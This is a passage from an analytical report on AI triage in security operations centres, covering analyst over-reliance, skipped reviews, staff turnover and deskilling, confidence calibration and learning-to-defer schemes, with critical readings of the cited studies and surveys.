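Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions to suit their routines and preferred report layout. Median similarity between its draft and the filed report was 98 per cent with the analysts' instructions and 70 per cent with the original ones. The researchers link this control to greater trust. A simpler explanation is that a draft in the analyst's preferred layout needs less editing, whether or not the analyst examines the evidence more closely.

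### Tools in a multinational's centre

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports six months of similar fieldwork at a multinational company. Two researchers and the security team built tools for writing database queries, finding computers that had stopped reporting to the security platform, and drafting accounts of an incident's cause.

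The analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and applied three tests before relying on it. They asked whether they could quickly check a result against known facts or expected patterns, whether similar inputs gave similar answers, and whether the tool saved more effort than verifying its output took. Only the first test can expose an error in a particular answer. A tool that consistently makes the same mistake would pass the second, and it would do very well on the third if analysts rarely verified its output.

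Early versions failed these tests. The query tool could not take in the details of an alert, so it filled in generic or invented values, and analysts did not adopt it. They used it more after the researchers added a box for log entries and examples from the team's own work. Analysts said the tools saved time, but Hahn and colleagues did not time the work. One new recruit began investigations by using the incident tool to suggest an approach and a possible cause. This may be useful training, but the recruit saw the AI's explanation before forming their own, which was associated with greater reliance on AI in earlier experiments.

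Making output easier to understand does not guarantee better decisions. Hahn and colleagues cite earlier work by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which a tool that explained its AI's output got limited use and did not improve analysts' accuracy.

The university and multinational studies share a senior researcher, Xinming Ou, and in both studies the people who judged the tools' success had also built them. The studies' agreement is therefore less convincing than agreement between independent groups would be.

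### How skipped reviews become normal

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, mostly in Western Europe. They included analysts, engineers, managers and staff who test defences by simulating attacks. All had used language models. One manager described how a centre could stop reviewing AI output without ever deciding to:

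1. People use a language model in daily life, find that it works and begin to trust it.
2. They use it in security work, where it also works well.
3. Someone skips a review because that is easier.
4. The person skips another, and then another, until skipping is a habit.
5. The model makes more and more of the decisions, and nobody notices the change.

The third and fourth steps are likely because skipping a review usually has no visible consequence. If one verdict in 200 is wrong, an analyst who skips 50 reviews has a 78 per cent chance of missing no errors. Even if one of the 50 verdicts is a missed attack, the centre may not find out for months. The skipped reviews therefore seem to have been unnecessary.

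The result is much like auto-closing, but without the sample checks that Sophos uses. Managers have no reason to order such checks, because the records still show that a person reviewed every verdict.

The drift the manager described was a risk that had not occurred at the centre, but other statements came from experience. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, and an engineer who used language models daily did not fully understand what the models did. The same manager had seen a model repeatedly flag the centre's nightly backups as data theft, a real case of the backup problem described earlier. One company with more than 150,000 employees had already used a language model to automate part of the response to alerts like the Lisbon one.

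None of the quoted practitioners identified an attack that got through because somebody trusted a wrong verdict. Their fears about breaches and disputes over blame were mostly expectations rather than experiences. Thurner and colleagues label each finding as experienced or envisioned, but they count a finding as experienced if even one participant had encountered it in practice. The paper's reviewers warned that this can make a problem seem better established than it is.

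The practitioners named seven human causes of over-reliance:

| Cause | Practitioners' explanation |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts with less knowledge trust suggestions more than senior staff do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift towards accepting output uncritically |
| Time pressure | A heavy workload makes the model's answer a tempting shortcut |
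| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity for critical evaluation |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with AI |

The experiments described earlier support some of these causes better than others. The effect of definitively worded advice fits presentation bias. Time pressure made pathologists' AI-induced errors larger but no more frequent. The evidence is mixed for familiarisation and normalisation, the two causes most relevant to long-term use.

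The interviews may also overstate or understate how common over-reliance is. Thurner and colleagues asked participants to rate five risks, including over-reliance, which may have made it seem more important. Participants may also have exaggerated how thoroughly they checked output.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

In earlier interview studies, practitioners complained mainly about false alarms. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried more about missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

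The change arises because a tool that gives verdicts can lead analysts to close a true alert. A tool that only raises alerts can overwhelm them, but it cannot close a true alert.

Most practitioners therefore wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. The university's Companion worked roughly this way, labelling only 38 of 108 tickets benign. This meant more work for analysts, who had to settle the other 70.

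Many practitioners also wanted the model to give reasons and sources so they could check its answers. Others doubted that this would help, because citations can be unreliable and the reasons given for a wrong conclusion can be persuasive. Nearly all mentioned giving models access to the organisation's own documents as a safeguard, but only one reported having done it.

### Checking as a new workload

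A centre that reviews AI output carefully may simply exchange one queue for another. Suppose it receives 500 alerts a day and its analysts handle each one in 7.6 minutes, the fastest median in the university study:

500 alerts × 7.6 minutes = 3,800 minutes ≈ 63 analyst-hours

Checking every alert would require nearly 11 analysts on duty, each with six productive hours. Even if AI halved the time per alert, a typical team would still be too small to check them all.

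In May 2026, ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them for *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026). All used AI at work, but they came from across the profession, not only from security operations centres. Over the previous year, 63 per cent said they had spent more time reviewing AI output, and 65 per cent said they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on it.

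ISC2 also reports that 89 per cent had experienced AI recommendations that led to wrong outcomes at their organisations. This figure is less solid than it looks. It seems to come from a question about who is held accountable in such cases:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The human decision-maker | 50% |
| It depends on how serious the problem is | 21% |
| Accountability is ambiguous | 10% |
| Nobody clearly owns the outcome | 8% |
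| Have not encountered a wrong outcome | Just over 10% |

The first four answers add up to 89 per cent. Someone who knows the employer's policy could choose one of them without having seen a wrong outcome. The figure also doesn't measure how often errors occur.

*Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* (Sivesind, 2026) calls the extra checking a "validation tax" and argues that it often uses up the time AI saves. The survey cannot establish this, because respondents reported only whether their checking time had increased, not the size of the increase or how much time AI had saved them elsewhere. Anyone who started using AI during the year would almost certainly spend more time reviewing its output.

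An analyst can truthfully report spending more time checking AI output while giving each verdict less scrutiny. For example, if an analyst used to spend 60 minutes a day on 20 AI verdicts and now spends 100 minutes on 100, total checking time has risen by two thirds, but the time per verdict has fallen from three minutes to one.

AI had reduced work-related stress for 48 per cent of respondents and increased it for 32 per cent. Among those with more stress, 74 per cent had increased the time they spent reviewing output, compared with 57 per cent of those with less. The extra checking may cause some of the stress, but anxious people may also check more, and unreliable tools could cause both the checking and the stress. Most of the less stressed group had also increased their checking, so more review does not always come with more stress.

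A clearer warning sign is that 24 per cent of respondents said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system had produced it. Another 40 per cent said this happened sometimes. Half said that the human decision-maker is held accountable for a wrong outcome. An analyst in that position has good reason to check the output, but may lack the information to do it well.

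The most plausible reading is that AI has created both useful scrutiny and a new source of fatigue, though the survey cannot show how much of each. Reviewing AI output takes time, which is well spent only if people find errors.

### Error detection over time

None of these studies compared how many errors the same analysts caught before and after long use of AI. ISC2 surveyed people once, and Thurner's participants described their habits in a single interview. The chat logs cover ten months but contain no test of whether analysts noticed wrong answers.

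The university study comes closest to showing how analysts check AI output, because it has both the AI's drafts and the analysts' final reports. Median similarity between them rose from 50 per cent before the screenshots to 97 per cent afterwards, but the earlier figure is based on only three tickets. Either better drafts or less careful reading could explain the rise. Researchers would need to know which drafts were wrong to distinguish between these explanations.

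Measuring a decline in scrutiny would also require many more wrong drafts than the study could supply. Suppose analysts catch 80 per cent of errors in their first month with an AI system and 60 per cent after a year. A study would need about 80 known errors at each point to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that decline at the usual level of statistical significance. The Companion's record covers only 108 tickets, and most of the drafts were probably correct.

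## Staff turnover, junior training and lost practice

People seldom stay long in security operations, so a study that followed the same analysts for years would lose many of them. Each departure also affects how well the remaining staff can check AI verdicts.

### What a centre loses when an analyst leaves

Analysts at the university centre could settle many of the Companion's uncertain verdicts because they knew that students run Cloudflare tunnels on their own devices. Playbooks often omit this kind of knowledge. Suppose the AI labels the Lisbon login benign and gives the company VPN as the reason. An analyst with four years at the company knows that the VPN has no server in Portugal and rejects the verdict at once. A replacement in their second week sees the kind of explanation that is usually right, and would have to look up the VPN's locations to discover the mistake. In TechTarget's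 *How to improve the SOC analyst experience*, Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24 says that a centre loses months of such understanding when a trained analyst leaves.

In the checking inequality, a departure lowers d, the chance that a check finds an error. With a check costing $40 and a missed attack costing $50,000, an analyst who finds 80 per cent of errors should check whenever more than one verdict in 1,000 is wrong. For a newcomer who finds only 20 per cent, checking breaks even at:

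q = 40 / (0.2 × 50,000) = 0.004

One verdict in 250 is wrong. When a newcomer replaces an experienced analyst, the newcomer has more reason to defer to the AI, and the centre has one fewer person who would have caught its mistakes.

Those who stay also take on the leaver's share of the queue. If eight analysts with six productive hours each divide 240 AI verdicts a day, they have 12 minutes for each verdict. If two of them leave, the other six have 9 minutes. The remaining analysts may also have fewer people to ask for help. When Moosmann and colleagues surveyed analysts at one European centre, 92 per cent said they consulted colleagues when unsure about an alert, and only 33 per cent said they would create a ticket and pass the case on.

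Newcomers have the advantage of not yet having learned the centre's bad habits. An analyst who has never closed forty VPN alerts in a row may read the next one more carefully. The turnover surveys count departures but not mistakes, so the size of turnover's net effect on missed attacks is unknown.

### How long analysts stay

The most useful figures on how long staff stay in a centre come from the SANS Institute's annual survey. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), sponsored by the software company Elastic, has the latest figures, and Splunk's *SANS 2022 SOC Survey* has the equivalent from three years earlier.

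Many other turnover statistics are older or measure something different. BetaNews reports high annual staff losses from a survey by CriticalStart, which sells managed security services. Barracuda's *Security analyst burnout should be top of mind on Labor Day* (2019) describes what appears to be the same survey and says it covered only 50 analysts. Three more surveys asked whether people intended to leave or were looking for another job. IANS (2026) ran one with Artico Search, a recruitment firm, and included every kind of security job. Dark Reading's *More Than 70% of SOC Analysts Experiencing Burnout* reports another by Tines, which sells automation for security teams. The third, Cyentia's *Voice of the Analyst Study*, was done in partnership with a vendor, Respond Software.

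| Original survey | Respondents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS 2025, from Crowley | Not given for this question | Typical stay | 3–5 years most common (31%); 10 years or more, 4% |
| SANS 2022, from Splunk | 236 | Average stay | 1–3 years most common (36%); under 5 years, 70% |
| CriticalStart 2019, from BetaNews | 50 | Annual turnover | Above 10% for 80% of respondents; a quarter or more for 35% |
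| IANS and Artico Search 2026 | Over 500, all security jobs | Intention | 34% plan to stay with their employer |
| Tines, from Dark Reading | 468 | Intention | Nearly 65% likely to change jobs within a year |
| Cyentia | 160 | Job search | One in three actively looking |

These figures fit together better than they seem to. In a team of constant size:

average stay in years = 1 / share of staff who leave each year

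An average stay of four years means that 25 per cent leave each year. If 65 per cent of analysts really changed jobs every year, the average stay would be about 18 months, far shorter than most centres report, so many people who say they are likely to leave must still be there a year later. Turnover cannot be calculated from the 34 per cent who plan to stay either, because some of the others may be undecided.

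Losing a quarter of the staff each year is still a lot. If a team of ten needs three months to replace each leaver and another six before the new analyst knows the network, 2.5 departures a year will leave about two of the ten posts empty or filled by a newcomer at any time. If people stay only two years on average, the number is nearly four. A centre may also lose its most valuable people, since Cyentia found dissatisfaction 25 per cent higher among experienced analysts.

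### The burnout cycle

In Tines' *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), 76 per cent of respondents had experienced burnout, and the main cause cited was heavy workloads. Fieldwork inside security operations centres suggests that workload is only part of the problem.

Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues based *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015) on six months of fieldwork in a corporate centre, and checked their conclusions against field notes from a university centre. Computer science students trained by an anthropologist took jobs as analysts and recorded what happened. According to *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, the researchers used this method because interviews give a shallow picture of the work and analysts don't tell outside researchers everything.

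The project eventually covered four years and five centres. *Humans Are Dynamic* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes how the students expected urgent investigations but found the work boring. The first student burned out within weeks. His job was to search 70 gigabytes of daily logs for the machine behind each malware alert. Each search took about ten minutes, and he did at least 15 a day.

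The resulting model has four factors, each of which strengthens the next:

1. Skills: managers give more access and freedom to analysts whom they trust to be careful.
2. Empowerment: analysts with that freedom can depart from the written procedure when a case requires it.
3. Creativity: they can then deal with situations they have not met before.
4. Growth: unfamiliar cases teach them something, which adds to their skills and their morale.

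The cycle can also run in reverse. The 2017 article describes a composite analyst, Adam, who tried to investigate alerts properly when he started but kept finding he had no access to the data. He now escalates anything difficult and closes the rest by following standard procedures, because his managers count closed events. He learns little, so they have no reason to trust him with more. The procedures help a beginner like him, but hold him back later if he is never allowed to question them.

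AI triage could put a junior analyst in much the same position. A junior who only approves the AI's verdicts and passes anything doubtful to a senior colleague never handles the unfamiliar cases that growth depends on. This extends the model beyond its evidence, because the fieldwork took place before these centres used language models.

The fieldwork is good evidence of how the four factors interact, because the students did the job themselves. It is weaker evidence that burnout causes missed attacks. Sundaramurthy and colleagues say burnout leads to poor judgements, but observing a centre does not show how many of its closed alerts were attacks.

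Later survey answers fit the model fairly well. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 26 per cent of respondents chose meaningful work as the most effective way to keep staff, 24 per cent chose career progression, 16 per cent training and 14 per cent money. These answers are opinions about what works rather than data on who stayed. The 2015 paper is also less favourable to career progression, which it describes as treating the symptoms. Managers and their staff may see the problem differently. In Crowley's survey, 59 per cent of security executives said that management paid close attention to hiring and retention, compared with 32 per cent of practitioners.

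### Routine alerts as training

Junior analysts have usually learned the job by handling the same few kinds of alert repeatedly. After reviewing dozens of VPN logins, they know what a normal one looks like and can notice an unusual one. AI triage takes over these cases. Juniors are left with the alerts the AI could not resolve, which require judgement they have had little chance to develop. Some years later, the centre has fewer senior analysts who can tell when the AI is wrong.

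This seems to contradict Sundaramurthy and colleagues, who see repetitive work as a cause of burnout and automation as one of the cures. They built a tool for the centre where the first student had struggled. It collected the facts about each malware alert and filled in the ticket, which cut a ten-minute task to ten seconds and gave analysts more time to investigate.

Both positions can be right, because repetition has diminishing value. An analyst learns a good deal from the first twenty VPN alerts and very little from the next thousand. It also matters which part of the work a centre automates. The 2017 tool identified the machine involved, its user and its location, and left analysts to work out how and why the infection had happened. An AI system that writes the verdict also takes over that second part, where most of the learning happens.

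Analysts do not seem to value routine work much as training. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Abnormal AI, a security vendor, in which 73 per cent of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. In the same report, 44 per cent of centres were planning to move tier 1 analysts into more senior roles. That may be good for the analysts who move up, provided they have already learned the basics, but it is unclear how the next group of recruits will learn them.

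Employers may already be cutting entry-level security jobs. In a 2026 workforce report from the SANS Institute, security and SOC analysts were the roles most affected by AI-related reductions, at 32 per cent. When asked which was the bigger problem, 60 per cent of organisations chose a lack of the right skills and 40 per cent chose a lack of people. The gap between the two had grown from four points to twenty in a year. SANS sells security training, so it benefits from concern about skills.

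### The Swimlane survey

The most direct survey evidence on AI and analysts' skills comes from Swimlane, which sells automation for security operations. It questioned 500 security staff and leaders in the United States and Britain, all at organisations that already used AI. Muncaster reports the main results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI has improved my job satisfaction | 88% |
| AI has limited my ability to build skills | 24% |
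| I could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation | 92% |
| Entry-level jobs will demand more | 37% |
| Juniors will have fewer chances to gain experience | 10% |
| New roles will appear in overseeing and checking AI | 41% |
| The career path will stay largely as it is | 1% |

About 120 people therefore felt that AI had held back their skills. According to Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, 91 per cent of them were satisfied, compared with 92 per cent of those who said that AI had helped them learn. A manager who watches only morale may not notice that some of the team feel this way.

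If those two percentages measure the same thing as the overall 88 per cent, the remaining respondents, who presumably saw little effect on their skills, must have been less satisfied than both groups. They may have used AI less, and heavy users might enjoy the lighter workload whether or not they learn anything.

The 24 per cent figure is a weak estimate of how many analysts are losing skills, and it could be too high or too low. People cannot easily judge what they would have learned without AI, and the sample included leaders who may do little triage.

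Help Net Security also reports that, where organisations had formally rewritten analysts' roles around higher-value work, 71 per cent of respondents said AI had significantly raised their satisfaction, compared with 29 per cent elsewhere. The survey does not show that rewriting the roles caused the difference. Leaders were more likely than practitioners to report both redesigned roles and greater satisfaction, so a larger share of leaders in the first group may explain part of the gap.

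Over-reliance topped the respondents' list of concerns about expanding AI. Yet more than nine in ten trusted themselves to spot a bad recommendation, and almost half said they would follow their own judgement if the AI's advice conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business. These conditions offer little protection when the AI wrongly labels an alert benign, because the analyst would first have to find the conflicting evidence, and closing an alert about a real attack doesn't disrupt the business at the time.

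### Confidence and understanding

Microsoft's trial gives some reason to doubt the 92 per cent. Only 54 per cent of analysts shown an attack labelled benign caught it, although they knew that some verdicts were wrong. The two figures come from different groups of people, and the trial used unfamiliar email, but the gap is large.

The test by Moosmann and colleagues suggests why analysts may overrate their checking. The 12 analysts worked without AI, which the study prohibited and their centre did not use, and judged 83 per cent of the cases correctly. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so somebody who dismissed everything would have scored 67 per cent. The analysts gave an explanation with 57 of their correct verdicts, and only 22 of those explanations, or 39 per cent, identified the real cause. (The case-by-case results add up to 23.)

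One case involved developers' machines making connections that a special firewall rule allowed. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one explained it correctly. Another wrote that somebody had downloaded Ubuntu, a common operating system. At this centre, such downloads call for further investigation because they can conceal an attack, so the same reasoning could lead an analyst to dismiss a real one.

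The analysts who gave the most correct verdicts did not give the most correct explanations either. Four analysts judged all six cases correctly but together gave only seven correct explanations out of a possible 24. The analyst with the most correct explanations, four, got one verdict wrong.

Experience and confidence were poor predictors of who understood the alerts. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own ability gave several sound explanations. A third, who was highly confident, finished in 18 of the 30 minutes allowed without examining details such as addresses and domains. The better performers compared several log fields, looked up the machine in the asset database and searched for related events.

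Moosmann and colleagues compared only a handful of people's answers and did not test the relationship statistically, so their result does not show that experience is useless. Nobody in the group had worked as a security operations analyst for more than three years, so the study could not compare newcomers with veterans. The analysts also expressed much less confidence than the respondents to Swimlane's survey. On average, they rated their confidence in interpreting and recognising alarms at about 2.7 out of 5.

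A study without AI can show how well analysts understand alerts by themselves, but not how many AI errors they would catch, because recognising a bad explanation is a different task from writing one. Some analysts may have known the cause but described it poorly in a few hurried words. An AI explanation might also have helped the analysts, since much of the information they called missing was in logs they had not managed to search.

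Analysts who judge by feel may accept a wrong explanation from the AI. If a connection seems normal to an analyst and the AI calls it benign, the analyst has no reason to test the AI's explanation, and "somebody downloaded Ubuntu" would sound plausible enough. To find out how often analysts accept wrong explanations, researchers would have to give them the same cases with AI explanations, some of them wrong.

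### Measured skill loss and slower learning in other work

Researchers have measured how AI affects unaided performance in other occupations. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The study covered only examinations performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

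Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors may have grown used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less actively without it. But this was an observational study, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the difference.

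A security operations centre would face a similar problem whenever its AI system went offline or failed to recognise an attack. The university analyst who no longer worked tickets without the Companion might still be able to work them well alone, but nobody would know until the tool was unavailable.

Two randomised trials tested people who were still learning, which makes them closer to the position of a junior analyst. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. They did not realise they had learned less, which is another reason to be cautious about Swimlane's self-reports.

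In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had little commercial interest in this result.

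None of these participants worked in security, and both trials measured learning over a short period. A junior analyst who sees hundreds of verdicts may pick up some of the reasoning gradually. But in both trials, people did less well unaided after practising with AI that would do the work for them, and AI triage does the work in much the same way for juniors who only approve its verdicts.

### AI as a teacher

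AI can also explain things to people who have nobody else to ask, perhaps because their senior colleagues are too busy. The new recruit at the multinational used the incident tool to get a starting point, and eSentire's analysts often asked GPT-4 about commands. A junior who reads a clear explanation of an unfamiliar PowerShell command may recognise it next time.

An older example comes from the centre where Sundaramurthy and colleagues built their tool. A manager saw how easy the tool was to use and told a compliance analyst to respond to malware alerts with it. The analyst was uncomfortable because the work was outside his expertise and the tool was still too technical for him. After he helped the researchers redesign the screens, he could do the work, and they report that his skills grew.

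These examples show people taking on work they could not do before. They are weaker evidence of learning, because no one tested the recruit or the compliance analyst without the tool. No one tested the Swimlane respondents who said AI had helped them learn without it either.

The Turkish trial provides the better evidence that AI can be used without harming learning. Another group of students used a version of the chatbot that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. Their practice scores rose by 127 per cent, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked the AI for explanations tended to score higher than those who let it write the code. However, the programmers chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated from the start.

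A triage system could also offer hints, for example by prompting a junior to check where the company's VPN servers are before it shows a verdict on the Lisbon login. Most of the systems described above instead show the verdict and its reasons straight away. Centres could make up for some of the lost routine work with practice cases, but they would need to test juniors with the AI switched off to know whether the hints or the practice cases had taught them anything.

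## Which alerts to leave to AI and which to give to analysts

Analysts who handled every alert would stay in practice but could not keep up, and if AI handled them all, nobody would catch its mistakes. A centre that splits alerts between the two needs a rule for which ones a person sees. The rule can depend on the type of alert, the AI's confidence in its verdict, how much harm a mistake could do, or how easily the centre can reverse an action.

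### Four rules for one alert

Suppose the AI gives the Lisbon login a 97 per cent chance of being benign. The four rules treat it differently:

| Rule | What happens to the Lisbon login | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert type | The AI closes it, because most distant logins are VPN use | A stolen password sets off the same type of alert |
| Confidence | The AI closes it if the threshold is 95 per cent, and an analyst gets it if the threshold is 99 | The 97 per cent may be wrong |
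| Cost of error | An analyst gets it, because the clerk can authorise payments | Somebody must keep a record of what each account can do |
| Reversibility | The AI may lock the account at once, and an analyst investigates afterwards | Restoring access takes staff time |

Dividing alerts by type is the easiest rule to explain, because a manager can write down which types the AI may close. It suits alerts where analysts have no information that the AI lacks. It suits the Cloudflare tunnel alerts at the university centre less well, because analysts settled many of those tickets with knowledge that the Companion lacked. A list of types also goes out of date, for example when a company opens an office in Lisbon and logins from there become normal. According to *REFINE* (2026), a paper on triage systems that adapt to such changes, CORTEX cannot update its strategy when an organisation's criteria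 change.

A centre can also divide the work within each alert, with the AI gathering the evidence and an analyst deciding. Banstola and colleagues designed the Companion this way after finding in their fieldwork that analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, but that the final decision depended on local knowledge. This can save time on each ticket, but an analyst still has to read every alert.

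*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these rules. It defines five levels of AI autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and matches each task to a level based on its complexity, importance to the business and risk. It illustrates the scheme with a language-model assistant in a simulated network. This example shows how a centre might apply the levels, but not whether doing so would reduce the number of missed attacks.

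### When confidence is misleading

A confidence threshold works only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 99.9 per cent confidence are right 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose a system closes 10,000 alerts at that level. If it is well calibrated, about 10 of them are attacks. If it is right only 99.5 per cent of the time, about 50 are attacks, but analysts see the same thing on their screens in both cases.

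A centre can correct an AI system's confidence scores by comparing them with the outcomes of past alerts. But centres rarely learn whether a closed alert was a real attack, and a correction based on last year's attacks may not fit this year's.

A classifier can also give a high confidence score to a type of attack that was not in its training data. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A²C*, trained a classifier on five types of network attack. Its F1 score was 99 per cent on those types and 33 per cent when the test included 17 new ones. The classifier had to assign every new attack to one of the five types it was trained on. A high confidence score from such a model therefore means only that an alert resembles one of those types more than the others.

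The cost of error determines where the threshold should be. To keep expected costs as low as possible, a centre should escalate an alert when the probability of an attack exceeds:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a false alarm costs $40 and a missed attack $50,000, the AI should close an alert only if its estimated chance of an attack is 0.08 per cent or less. Few centres could check calibration at that level, because they would have to investigate about 12,500 closed alerts near the threshold to expect to find ten attacks.

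*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* recommends showing analysts both a tool's record of reliability over time and its confidence in each recommendation. The record alone may not help much, since analysts in Microsoft's trial knew the agent's error rates and still accepted many of its wrong verdicts.

### A simulation of cost-based thresholds

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir tested an escalation threshold based on the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms. They trained two standard classifiers on a public set of network records and simulated three interfaces. The baseline interface showed only a verdict, with escalation at a probability of 50 per cent. The "misaligned" interface showed uncalibrated confidence, and the researchers assumed that analysts would escalate only at 70 per cent or more. The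 "aligned" interface showed calibrated confidence and recommended escalation from 9.1 per cent, the correct threshold if a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Interface | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
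| Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

With misses weighted tenfold, the aligned interface cut the weighted error total by 83 per cent for logistic regression and 93 per cent for the random forest. But no analyst took part, and the simulation represented each of the three interfaces as a threshold. A much lower threshold will nearly always catch more attacks, which greatly reduces the total when misses are weighted so heavily. The simulation also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it cannot show how much calibration contributed.

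Two of the paper's other claims are weaker than they appear. The aligned interface has a safety rule that escalates alerts whose probability is between 45 and 55 per cent, but those alerts are already far above the 9.1 per cent threshold, so the rule never changes a decision. Misaligned confidence also did not clearly harm both models, since the random forest missed only 109 more attacks than at baseline and its total cost fell slightly.

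The results depend on analysts following the recommendation every time. Some might refuse to escalate an alert with a 10 per cent chance of being an attack, especially after a long run of harmless alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners that could test this, but they leave it for future work.

### Learning to defer

The AI's confidence says nothing about whether a person would do better. A learning-to-defer system estimates that too. It trains on past cases for which it has both the true answer and a person's answer, and learns which cases people tend to get right. It then hands over a case when:

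probability that the analyst is right ≥ probability that the AI is right

Suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each of two alerts, one about a Cloudflare tunnel and one about a disguised script. Analysts judge 95 per cent of tunnel alerts correctly but only 65 per cent of disguised scripts. A system with a 90 per cent confidence threshold would send both alerts to an analyst, while a learning-to-defer system would send only the tunnel alert, because analysts are more likely than the AI to judge it correctly.

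This basic rule treats all errors as equally bad and assumes that analysts have unlimited time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team. The rule would send that analyst every case, when they should get the hardest ones.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. A third component assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload. The method needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed a decision from every member. In tests with nine synthetic fraud analysts, it reduced the cost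 of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent compared with other methods. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection.

They also warn against a common way of training these systems, which has the AI concentrate on the cases it will keep. An AI trained this way performs worst on the cases it normally hands over, which are the ones it would have to judge if two analysts called in sick.

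An analyst's time also becomes more valuable as the queue grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a language-model system that learns how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence, using human feedback that arrives late and only for the cases it handed over. Because experts have limited capacity, handing over a case is harder to justify when they are already busy. An alert that would go to an analyst on a quiet morning might therefore stay with the AI during a backlog.

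Fatigue can change how accurate an analyst is compared with the AI. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. The paper's system tracks a person's recent accuracy and leaves more cases to the AI when that accuracy falls.

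Mou and colleagues tested the system on image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech. In the image task, it raised overall accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points over a system that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session, and the system lost at most 0.4 points when it had no feedback on the person's answers. A security centre might get much of the benefit from knowing how long an analyst has been on shift, if analysts tire predictably.

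That would be useful, because a centre seldom learns whether an analyst was right to close an alert. Fraud teams have a similar problem, since they never find out whether a purchase they declined was fraudulent. A system trained only on confirmed outcomes would learn from an unusual selection of alerts, and one trained on analysts' verdicts, as AACT is, would learn their mistakes. Tracking accuracy also carries the risk that managers could use the records to monitor individual workers, as Mou and colleagues point out.

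### A²C: automation, assistance and joint investigation

Learning to defer assumes that either the AI or the person can reach the right answer. The A²C scheme adds a step for alerts that neither can settle alone:

1. Automation: a component called the rejector compares the alert with the AI's training data. If the alert looks familiar, the AI classifies it.
2. Assistance: if the alert looks unfamiliar, an analyst receives it with the reason for the handover, the AI's probabilities and outside threat reports.
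3. Joint investigation: if the analyst still can't decide, they and an AI collaborator look for more evidence together until the analyst reaches a decision.

A new kind of malware might go through all three steps, but the Lisbon login might not get past the first, because a login with a stolen password looks much like any other. The second step could also encourage automation bias, because the analyst sees the AI's probabilities for an alert the AI has just failed to recognise.

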